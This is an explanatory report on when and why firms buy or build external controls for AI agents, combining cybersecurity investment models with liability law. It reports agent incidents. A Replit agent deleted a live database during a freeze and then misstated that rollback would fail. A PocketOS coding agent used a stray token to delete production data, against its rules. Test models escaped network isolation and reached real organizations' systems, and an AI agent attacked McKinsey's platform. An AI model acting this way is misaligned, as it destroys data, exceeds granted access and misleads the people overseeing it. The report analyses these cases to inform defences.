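# When firms adopt external controls on their AI agents, and why they buy or build them

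## AI agents, external controls and the losses at stake

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or moving money, with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan in real systems. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchasing, which means giving them access to code, customer records and sometimes bank accounts.

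The deployer is the firm that puts an agent to work in its own business, whoever made the model. Several other companies are usually involved. One trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and a third may host the data the agent uses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) separates these parties because each can end up with a loss. The report is about insuring agents, and its lead author works for a company that sells such insurance. Each party can also blame the others. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes (2026) describes the likely dispute, in which the business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access.

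An external control is a safeguard outside the agent's model that limits, records, checks or stops what the agent does. A developer can train a model to be careful, and a deployer can write "never delete live data" into its instructions, but both safeguards fail if the model does not comply. An access setting that blocks the agent from deleting data works whatever the model outputs. An incident is an event in which an agent causes or nearly causes loss to the deployer or others.

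According to IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026), 95% of enterprises worldwide had at least one "agent-enabled workflow" in production in July 2026, and the average organization had about 11. The most common uses were IT operations and software development (71% of organizations), customer service (43%), and supply chain and procurement (36%). Enterprises that could see their agent costs spent an average of $117,558 a month running agents. However, "agent-enabled workflow" is a broad term, and the 95% figure gives little indication of how many of these agents can pay a bill or wipe a disk.

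Controls seem to lag behind. IDC found that 92% of organizations call a policy on agent identity critical, but only 44% have one. IDC sells advice on this problem, which is a reason for some caution, but Trout and colleagues cite a separate survey in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. They also cite a finding that some 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, which is also a safeguard but can be expensive.

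### Where the controls act

An imaginary manufacturer uses an AI agent, with ordinary controls, to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, finds the matching purchase order, updates the supplier's record if something has changed, and sends the payment.

The earliest controls apply before the agent starts work. An inventory lists every agent the firm runs and names a person responsible for each. Identity means that each agent signs in with its own account rather than an employee's. Without these two controls, the firm cannot tell which actions the agent took, and it cannot revoke the agent's access without also locking out an employee.

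Permission limits determine what that account can reach. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders and prepare payments, but it doesn't need to see payroll or delete supplier records. The limit is often set in a token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. A token can give access to one project or to everything the firm owns.

Logging records the agent's trace, the sequence of its actions and messages during the task. A log lets people reconstruct events afterwards and notice trouble early if someone is reading it as the agent works, but it does not prevent anything by itself.

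Suppose an invoice arrives with new bank details for an existing supplier, a common form of fraud. The agent updates the record and submits a $60,000 payment request to the payment system. A runtime check is software that sits between the agent and that system and examines the request before it takes effect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that can let the action through, send it for review, run it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm) or stop it. The method scores each action on how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the step is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss would trace back to it, then multiplies the result by how hard the action is to reverse. Reading a file scores zero because there is nothing to reverse.

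A payment to a new account is hard to reverse, so the check would probably require human approval, and someone in accounts would phone the supplier. Most managers think of this control first, and it takes the most time because the work waits until a person gets to it.

The last control is shut-off, in which the firm cancels the agent's credentials or kills the process. How much loss this prevents depends on how soon somebody notices the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organizations. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the institute said it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Some agents do their damage much faster than that, and in those cases the useful control is a way to undo their actions.

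### What has gone wrong so far

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The deletion happened during a freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Evidently the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, with no technical block on changes. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. The direct cost was small, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). Masad also listed fixes for the gaps the incident had exposed. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started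 work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The PocketOS case of April 2026 did more harm. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms and similar businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during routine work in a test environment. The agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file to send one delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later the production database was gone and, as far as Crane could see, so were its backups.

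PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived at counters where staff had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The agent had written rules against destructive commands and broke them. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing". The host's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could already be undone for 48 hours, but those made through the older route that the agent used could not. Crane complained that the permissions on Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make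 the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. On either account, three basic controls were missing: a token limited to its job, a confirmation step and an undo. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to every deletion route.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security company used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its roughly 43,000 employees. The agent started without a password and worked without human involvement. Within two hours, on 28 February 2026, it could read and change the production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages. The database also held Lilli's instructions, so a hostile intruder could have quietly changed the advice that consultants were getting.

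McKinsey (2026) confirmed the weakness, fixed it within hours and said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence of access to client data. Although CodeWall had a product to promote and McKinsey had a reputation to protect, both agree that the weakness was real. Twenty-two of the platform's more than 200 connection points required no login, and The Stack quoted a security director who called the flaws classic failures of application security. Controls on AI agents would not necessarily have fixed them.

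AI developers then made a series of disclosures themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models under test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An OpenAI team had seen some of the forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the alert that exposed the full incident came on 19 July.

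The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models reached real organizations' systems. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. Anthropic says it would have helped to test every route to the internet beforehand and watch the logs as the tests ran. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth case, SecurityWeek reported. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August and also traced it to a misconfiguration at Irregular, according to Ortutay. *OpenAI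 Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal in June.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases arose in tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that their public products carry. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behavior. The disclosures are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary deployer's customer-service agent will misbehave, but better evidence of what happens when a boundary fails. They also show that an external control can fail because it was never really in place, as with Anthropic's isolation, or because the models get past it, as they did with OpenAI's.

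None of these accounts gives a dollar figure for the loss, which is the number a firm most needs when deciding what to spend on controls. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, note that the three developers' incidents caused no reported damage. That is true of insurance claims, but it leaves out the staff time, the outside investigators and, at OpenAI, the delayed training runs.

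### When a control pays

The decision itself is easy to state. A control is worth having when

*loss prevented + premium saved + business made possible > price + cost of delay*

The loss prevented is the expected loss without the control minus the expected loss with it, where expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The premium saved is the discount an insurer gives the firm for using the control. The business made possible includes customers who would otherwise refuse to sign and tasks the firm would otherwise not trust to an agent.

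In a made-up example, the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year, one of which goes to a fraudster and costs the firm $40,000. Human approval of every payment would catch 60% of such losses, saving $24,000 a year on average, but it would cost $30,000 at $3 a payment in wages and delay. If the 1,000 riskiest payments carry three quarters of the expected loss, requiring approval for only those would save $18,000 and cost $3,000. Approving every payment would also become worthwhile if an insurer gave the firm a $7,000 discount for doing so, though the firm would come out only $1,000 ahead.

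Xu and colleagues apply the same logic to a single action, deriving a rule to intervene exactly when the expected loss avoided at least equals the extra cost of intervening. In symbols, E[*Y*(allow) − *Y*(intervene)] ≥ *K*(intervene) − *K*(allow), where *Y* is the insured loss and *K* the cost of the control. A blanket ban on dangerous tools is therefore usually wasteful, since a delete command that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous in a live one. To justify automating a task at all, they require the benefit to exceed the combined premium, cost of control and remaining risk. They also add a charge for tail loss, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. If a single incident could close a firm, the firm has reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

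This rule describes how firms ought to choose, and the PocketOS case shows two ways real choices depart from it. A narrower token would have cost almost nothing, so almost any estimate of the risk would have justified one. But Crane did not know that the token could delete anything, and so did not weigh that risk. Much of the harm also fell on the rental companies and their customers. A deployer that considers only its own finances will count such losses only to the extent that it bears them through lawsuits or lost business.

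There are four main views of what determines when firms adopt controls in practice. The first is that waiting is often a sound investment decision, because agents and controls are changing quickly and a firm that waits will know more when it does spend. The second is that firms spend too little until something goes wrong. The third is that firms adopt controls because laws require them or customers won't sign a contract without them. The fourth is that insurers will push firms to adopt controls by charging careless deployers more or refusing to cover them.

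## The view that waiting is a sound investment decision

A firm that has spent little on controls for its AI agents may have decided to do so after careful thought. Protection has diminishing returns, so the right amount to spend can be far below the loss at stake. A firm that is unsure what it needs may also do better to find out before spending the money. Economists developed both arguments for cybersecurity, mostly before firms had AI agents, so the arguments need some adapting to apply to agents.

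### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, set out the standard model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm owns something that others might attack, such as a customer list, and must decide how much more, *z*, to spend protecting it. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody tries one, so the expected loss without further spending is *vL*. Gordon and Loeb note that the model could also guide the protection of other assets. With an AI agent, the "attack" might be a forged invoice, or just an opportunity for a bad mistake, such as a file containing a token that grants far more access than the task needs.

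Spending lowers the probability of a successful attack from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). Gordon and Loeb assume that something perfectly safe stays safe, that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money brings it all the way to zero. The firm chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z*

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This is the first-order condition, which in symbols is

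*−S′(z, v)L = 1*

where *S′* is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises.

Suppose an agent puts *L* = $5 million at risk and *v* = 0.2, which makes the expected loss $1 million. Suppose also that *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), with α = 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 then halves the probability of a loss and saves $500,000 on average. The second $100,000 saves another $167,000. The third saves only $83,000, so the firm should stop before it has spent all of that. For this function the first-order condition becomes *v*α*L*/(α*z* + 1)² = 1, which gives

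*z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α = (√10 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ $216,000*

At that point the probability of a loss has fallen from 20% to 6.3%, and the firm's expected loss is still $316,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $76,000, so it isn't worthwhile, even though if the loss happens somebody will ask why the firm didn't spend it.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is a ceiling on *z* as a share of *vL*, which they prove for two classes of function. The example above uses the first class, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where β is at least 1 and a higher β means that *S* falls faster as spending rises. The share in that class never exceeds (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β = 1, about 30% when β = 2, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. In the second class, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), the share equals (ln *x*)/*x*, where *x* = −α*vL* ln *v*, and it peaks at 1/e when *x*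 = e. In the example, the general ceiling is about $368,000, the ceiling for β = 1 is $250,000, and the firm spends $216,000. With the same numbers in the second function, it would spend about $173,000.

A firm should spend nothing if the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. With the function in the example, this is true whenever the expected loss is under $100,000, and many small agent deployments may fall below that line. In the other class of function, very exposed assets may not be worth protecting either. With *L* at $400,000 and the same α, Gordon and Loeb calculate that spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, each dollar reduces the risk too little to justify spending it. A firm whose agent is that exposed can instead take the job away from the agent.

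Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit only for their two classes of functions and left open whether it holds for other functions that meet their assumptions. Active Cyber (2026), covering a conference that honored the model, restates it as a level that the best investment "typically should not exceed". Gordon and Loeb also assumed that new protection has no fixed cost. With a fixed cost, the best investment can be well above 37% of the expected loss. For example, if a control costs $900,000, works only if the firm buys all of it, and removes the whole $1 million expected loss, it is worth buying at 90% of that loss.

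Some agent controls are lumpy in this way. A runtime check on payments does little until every route to the payment system passes through it. Railway's undo feature missed the PocketOS deletion because the feature didn't cover every route for deleting data. Some spending may not reduce risk at all, since a monitoring tool that can read everything an agent touches gives intruders another target.

Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told a congressional subcommittee that the model was best viewed as a framework, and that a firm's chance of finding the exact optimum was close to zero. The model's general pattern is more useful than its percentage. Most of the reduction in expected loss comes from the first money spent on protection, and a firm that spends well below its expected loss may be behaving sensibly. But a firm with a $1 million expected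 loss is not behaving sensibly if it spends nothing when $100,000 would reduce that loss by $500,000.

### The option to wait

The firm in the 2002 model decides only once, but real firms can usually wait and buy a control next year, and that option has value. In finance, it is known as a real option, which is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, explain that the option to postpone a purchase is worth more when the payoff is more uncertain and when the firm can't get its money back. They build on a 2003 paper by Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn, which was, as far as they know, the first to apply the idea explicitly to cybersecurity.

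A hypothetical firm could spend $600,000, which it can't recover afterwards, on rebuilding its systems so that every agent has its own identity and narrow permissions. The firm estimates a 30% chance that the work would prevent $400,000 of losses a year and a 70% chance that it would prevent only $20,000 a year. The savings come at the start of each year and continue forever, so at a discount rate of 10%, each dollar of annual savings is worth $11 today.

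The expected saving is $134,000 a year, so buying now is worth 11 × $134,000 − $600,000 = $874,000. A manager applying an ordinary cost-benefit test would buy now.

Now suppose the firm can run its agents for a year without the control and learn which case it is in. If the losses are high, it buys. If they are low, it keeps its money, because the control would bring in $220,000 and cost $600,000. Waiting is therefore worth

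*0.3 × (11 × $400,000 − $600,000)/1.1 ≈ $1,036,000*

Waiting beats buying now by about $162,000. It removes a 70% chance of wasting $380,000, which is worth $266,000, but it also delays the good outcome by a year, which costs about $104,000. In the meantime, the firm may well suffer losses that the control would have prevented, and a reporter looking at those losses would have trouble telling this firm from a negligent one.

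Waiting looks even better when the technology is changing fast. If the price of the control falls to $400,000 in a year, waiting is worth about $1,091,000. If the control will be obsolete five years from now, no matter when the firm buys it, buying now loses $41,000 on average, while waiting a year and then deciding is worth $217,000. Chronopoulos and colleagues (2018) model this in *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* by letting attacks and better controls arrive at random times. Firms that deploy agents face the same problem, because a product designed for this year's agents may work poorly with next year's.

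The argument for waiting applies mainly to expensive purchases that a firm can't reverse. In an example from 2003 that Gordon and colleagues retell, a company has a security budget of $2.5 million. It immediately spends $1.5 million on basics such as firewalls, anti-malware software and staff training. It is considering spending the other $1 million on a consulting contract that it can't cancel for a refund. The contract would save either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will learn which after one month. Signing now is worth $440,000 and waiting a month is worth $600,000, so the company waits. For AI agents, the equivalent basics are an inventory, separate accounts and limited tokens. These are mostly cheap, so delaying them saves little money. The case for delay is also weaker for a subscription that the firm can cancel, because the purchase is reversible.

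Firms can also learn faster by sharing information about breaches than by waiting for their own losses. Gordon and colleagues rerun the example with a company in a group whose members tell each other about breaches. The group's information lets the company predict with 85% accuracy whether its savings will be high or low. It signs at once if the prediction is high and waits a month if it is low. This plan is worth $646,000, or $46,000 more than simply waiting. The accuracy has to be above about 72% for the plan to be worth more than waiting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited this work in justifying its rule on the disclosure of cyber incidents, according to the University of Maryland's *Lucyshyn's Coauthored Work Cited in SEC Rule on Cyber Incident Disclosure*.

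However, better information doesn't always lead firms to spend sooner. Cai and Zhao (2023), in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity*, find that news of low benefits makes a firm more likely to put off its investment, and that when the shared information is very accurate, a firm may sometimes wait even after good news. This seems right, if incomplete. A firm that hears from ten similar firms that their agents have caused no trouble has a reason to wait.

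Gordon and colleagues expect shared information to be most accurate among similar firms in one industry. Many of the best-documented agent incidents of 2026 fall short of that standard because they came from tests of hacking ability. Crane's account of PocketOS is probably more useful to the typical deployer, but it covers only one case.

### Letting incidents show where to spend

So far the firm has been unsure how much a control would save, but it may also not know which control it needs. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, model a defender who faces many possible attacks, each with its own defense. The defender knows what the defenses cost but has only a rough idea of how hard each attack is, which the attacker knows exactly. In each round the defender chooses which defenses to buy, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The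 defender sees what happened and can block that attack in the next round.

Böhme and Moore compare two defenders, one who gets a single chance to spend on defenses and one who can add defenses later. They assume 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs $25,000.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defenses bought | One chance: return on spending | Repeated chances: defenses bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: return on spending |
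|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 easiest attacks and the attacker gives up. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose every defense at the start buys an extra one to be safe, which lowers the return. A defender who can add defenses later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks (6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%), but still earns a much better return because it spends less on weaknesses that nobody would have exploited. Better spending can therefore come with a rise in incidents. Böhme and Moore suggest that some of the breaches in the news are side effects of a sensible strategy.

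In the lower rows, a defender with only one chance to buy controls and very little idea of where the attacks will come from buys nothing and suffers an attack in every round. Buying some controls at the start becomes worthwhile for this defender only if it can also spend later. For a firm deploying agents in a field it barely understands, a plan to add controls in stages may be the realistic alternative to doing nothing.

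British banks played something like this game with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected, but they had not foreseen how quickly criminals would move to cash machines abroad and to purchases where nobody presents a card. Many banks then began to issue devices that check PINs for online payments.

An agent can expose the weakest link in a firm's defenses without an attacker. Replit and Railway each fixed a particular gap only after an agent had deleted a customer's data. Both fixes look obvious now, but each gap must have been one of many possible problems until the incident made it a priority. PocketOS and its customers bore the harm in Railway's case, and Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model leaves out costs that fall on others.

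The two models differ on one point, the effect of a large irreversible cost. In the option argument, such a cost is a reason to wait. When Böhme and Moore add such costs to their game, the defender with repeated chances to buy buys more at the start, at least under moderate uncertainty. Presumably this is because a defense costs the same whenever the firm buys it, but protects for more rounds if the firm buys it early. Whether a control's high cost is a reason to wait thus depends on what the firm stands to learn.

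### When waiting stops paying

In all of these models, the firm survives its first loss. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about averages, and they set aside catastrophic losses. In Böhme and Moore's calculation, a successful attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value. But a small company whose agent deletes its production database and the backups may not survive. In the option example, waiting was ahead by $162,000. Suppose the estimates left out a 2% chance, during the first year, of an incident that would close a firm worth $10 million, and that the control would prevent it. Including that risk adds $200,000 to the cost of waiting, so the firm should buy now. A risk-averse firm would buy at a lower probability of such an incident than a firm that cares only about averages.

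A firm that waits also assumes that next year's threat will resemble this year's. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to drop that assumption. In its model, a firm can adjust its spending continuously over a year. Cyberattacks arrive about 60 times a year on average, and each one raises the chance of another soon afterwards, as happens when word of a software flaw spreads. Protection loses nearly a fifth of its value each year, and an average breach costs $10,000.

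In their simulations, a firm that starts with no added protection and then spends optimally cuts its expected losses from $395,000 to $142,000. Adjusting spending as attacks arrive beats the best constant rate of spending by up to 15%, but by less than 3% for a firm that starts out well protected. Much of the benefit comes from knowing how often attacks happen. For a firm starting from nothing, the adaptive policy gains 8–11% over a plan that badly underestimates the attack rate, and less than 1% over one that gets the average rate right but ignores the way attacks cluster.

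Callegaro and colleagues also find that a firm should spend more when attacks cluster. But the setting they change to make attacks cluster more also roughly doubles the long-run number of attacks, from about 33 a year to 67, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. Their result on obsolescence is clearer. When protection becomes obsolete quickly, the firm should buy less of it, as Krutilla and colleagues (2021) had found in a simpler model without random attacks.

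This gives some support for spending less on agent controls while they are still changing quickly, but not for spending late. The firm in Callegaro and colleagues' model spends fastest when its protection is low, and under their standard assumptions the rate declines over the year. It has no reason to wait and learn, because it already knows every probability in the model. Firms deploying agents don't know these probabilities, so the model doesn't refute the option argument for waiting. But incidents can cluster, which is a problem for firms that plan to buy controls after the first one. If a flaw in a popular model or tool causes the first incident, a second may follow while the firm is still choosing a vendor.

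The case for waiting may be weakest in its assumption about how much a firm learns in a year. In the option example, the firm learned the truth in twelve months. Suppose instead that the $400,000 a year is really a 10% annual chance of a $4 million incident, and the $20,000 is a 0.5% chance of the same incident. The firm begins with a 30% belief that it is in the dangerous case. After a year without an incident, that belief should fall to 28%. The control is still worth buying, and it would also have been worth buying after an incident, so the firm has learned nothing that changes its decision. Waiting has only delayed a purchase worth $874,000 by a year, which reduces its value to about $795,000. It would take 15 years without an incident for the belief to drop below 9%, the point at which the control stops being worth its price.

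Waiting teaches a firm little about rare, large losses, because nobody will be running the same agent in 15 years. It works much better for frequent, small losses. A firm whose agent sends out a few wrong refunds a week will know within a month or two what they cost, and can then decide whether a tighter check is worth having.

A firm can't learn from losses it doesn't see, however frequent they are. The victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own staff had seen. Gordon told Congress that the better a firm's security is, the fewer losses it observes, which leaves it with less evidence to justify the security budget. He called estimating the probabilities "more an art than a science", but said this was no excuse for not trying.

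*Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment* (Benaroch, 2018) criticizes the classic option models for assuming that only time can resolve uncertainty, when a firm can also pay to reduce it. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) makes a similar change to Böhme and Moore's game by letting the defender spend money on finding flaws before the system goes live. This reduces the defender's uncertainty about where attacks will come and makes them more expensive for the attacker.

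For agents, the cheapest purchases of this kind are a log that somebody reads and a trial run on a copy of the firm's systems. A hired attacker costs more but can work quickly, as CodeWall's agent did at McKinsey. A firm that pays for these first and delays the $600,000 rebuild until it has the results can reasonably claim that it has a reason to wait.

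## The view that firms spend too little until something goes wrong

In the last section's calculations, the firm bore the whole loss and judged the odds without bias. A firm can spend too little on purpose if it bears only part of the loss, or by mistake if it misjudges the odds.

Economists call a loss an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders factory supplies. A bad order affects the supplier, the supplier's rivals and, if the part matters for safety, the workers who use it. None of them agreed to let an agent place orders. A clerk could make the same mistake, but an agent may repeat it many times before anyone checks.

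### What a firm spends when others share the loss

In the earlier example from Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm with an expected loss of $1 million should spend $216,000 on protection. Suppose now that the firm bears only 40% of any loss and its customers bear the rest. Its own loss is 0.4*L*, which replaces *L* in the formula:

*z = (√(0.4vαL) − 1)/α = (√4 − 1)/0.00001 = $100,000*

If the firm bears 10%, the square root is 1 and it spends nothing.

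| Share of the loss the firm bears | Spending | Expected loss that remains | Part of it that falls on others | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $216,000 | $316,000 | $0 | $532,000 |
| 40% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

The 40% firm spends less than half of the right amount, but its total cost is only 13% above the minimum, because the first dollars spent bring most of the reduction in losses. The 10% firm's total cost is nearly double the minimum.

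Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues later added outside losses to the model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes this extension, in which the 37% ceiling applies to private and outside losses combined. A manager at the 40% firm who applied the ceiling only to the firm's own $400,000 would think it prudent to spend no more than $147,000.

Managers do seem to overlook losses that fall on outsiders. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior finance and security executives about their cybersecurity budgets and found that they gave these externalities little or no weight. There is also some evidence that firms behave differently when they have to bear the loss. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway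 and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks in those countries grew careless until fraud became widespread. The American banks suffered less fraud and also spent less on security. Making a firm bear the loss may therefore improve both its choice of security measures and the amount it spends on them, though a comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes.

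### Who pays for what an agent does

A deployer's share of a loss depends partly on its contracts. Companies that sell models and software usually refuse to pay consequential damages, the losses that follow from a failure, such as the business a customer loses while its data is missing. They also cap their remaining liability. The commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 did both, and set the cap at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under terms like these, a deployer that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 of a $1 million loss.

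Such a clause should make the deployer more careful, since the deployer bears the loss. But many deployers sell services of their own and can put the same clause in their customers' contracts. A booking-software company, for example, can disclaim liability for losses to the rental firms that use it, and the firms' renters have no contract with the software company. Each firm therefore has reason to buy controls only for the part of the loss it can't pass on.

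Courts sometimes refuse to let a firm pass the loss on. The largest recent dispute involves ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the contract limit.

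The best-known ruling against a firm for what its AI told a customer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a much smaller sum. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal called it remarkable that Air Canada was, as the tribunal understood it, in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

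The reasoning in the Air Canada decision carries over easily to agents, though the airline's chatbot only answered questions and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Nobody can sue software, so a customer will pursue the firm that deployed it. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants are also trying to hold vendors liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday, which made the screening software, on the theory that employers had delegated hiring decisions to the company.

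It's harder to predict how a court would treat a mistake in a contract that an agent made. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), automated programs on a cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market price after an oversight at the exchange disabled part of its own software. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer knew when writing the program. When an agent works out its own steps, no programmer has chosen them, so it's unclear whose knowledge a court would examine.

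Strangers have weaker claims than customers. They usually have to prove negligence, and American courts generally don't compensate them for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A renter who loses a holiday because an agent deleted a software company's bookings may have no claim against that company.

A stranger harmed by an agent also has to find out whose agent it was. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a record of the agent's decisions and actions as a precondition for any liability rule to work, since nobody can charge a loss to a firm without tracing it there. That record helps a deployer catch its agent's errors, but it is also the best evidence against the deployer. A firm that expects to cause mostly untraceable losses therefore has a reason to log less, unless a law or contract requires the log.

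### Firms with little to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and firms that might cause more harm than their assets and insurance could cover. They take too little care because a court can't make them pay for the full loss.

In the running example, suppose that an attack or an opportunity for a serious mistake is certain to come, so that *L* is a $5 million loss, and that all of it falls on customers who can sue. A firm with $2 million can lose at most 40% of it, and a firm with $500,000 can lose at most 10%. The first firm will therefore spend $100,000 and the second nothing, like the firms in the table, even though the law makes both liable for the full loss. Large companies can be in the same position. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that corporate limited liability and legal caps on damages have the same effect as a lack of assets, and a large company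 could presumably put a risky agent in a small subsidiary.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing. If a court accepts $216,000 of protection as reasonable care, the firm with $2 million will spend that much, because spending $100,000 and risking its assets would cost it $300,000 on average. Any firm with more than $1.25 million would do the same. The firm with $500,000 still spends nothing, since it stands to lose only $100,000 on average. A clear standard of care could therefore stop medium-sized firms from spending too little, but courts haven't yet settled what counts as reasonable care over an agent.

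In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers requiring the smallest firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance before they take part in a risky activity. Either rule may lead these firms to take more care, but it may also shut out some that ought to take part. Compulsory insurance tends to increase care when the insurer can observe how much care a firm takes, and to reduce it otherwise.

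### Partners with weak controls

A firm's weak controls can expose the firms it deals with. Anderson notes that computer owners who happily pay to protect their machines will pay almost nothing to stop them being used to attack somebody else. Kunreuther and Heal, in *Interdependent Security* (2003), studied how this exposure affects the other firms' incentives. Their main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

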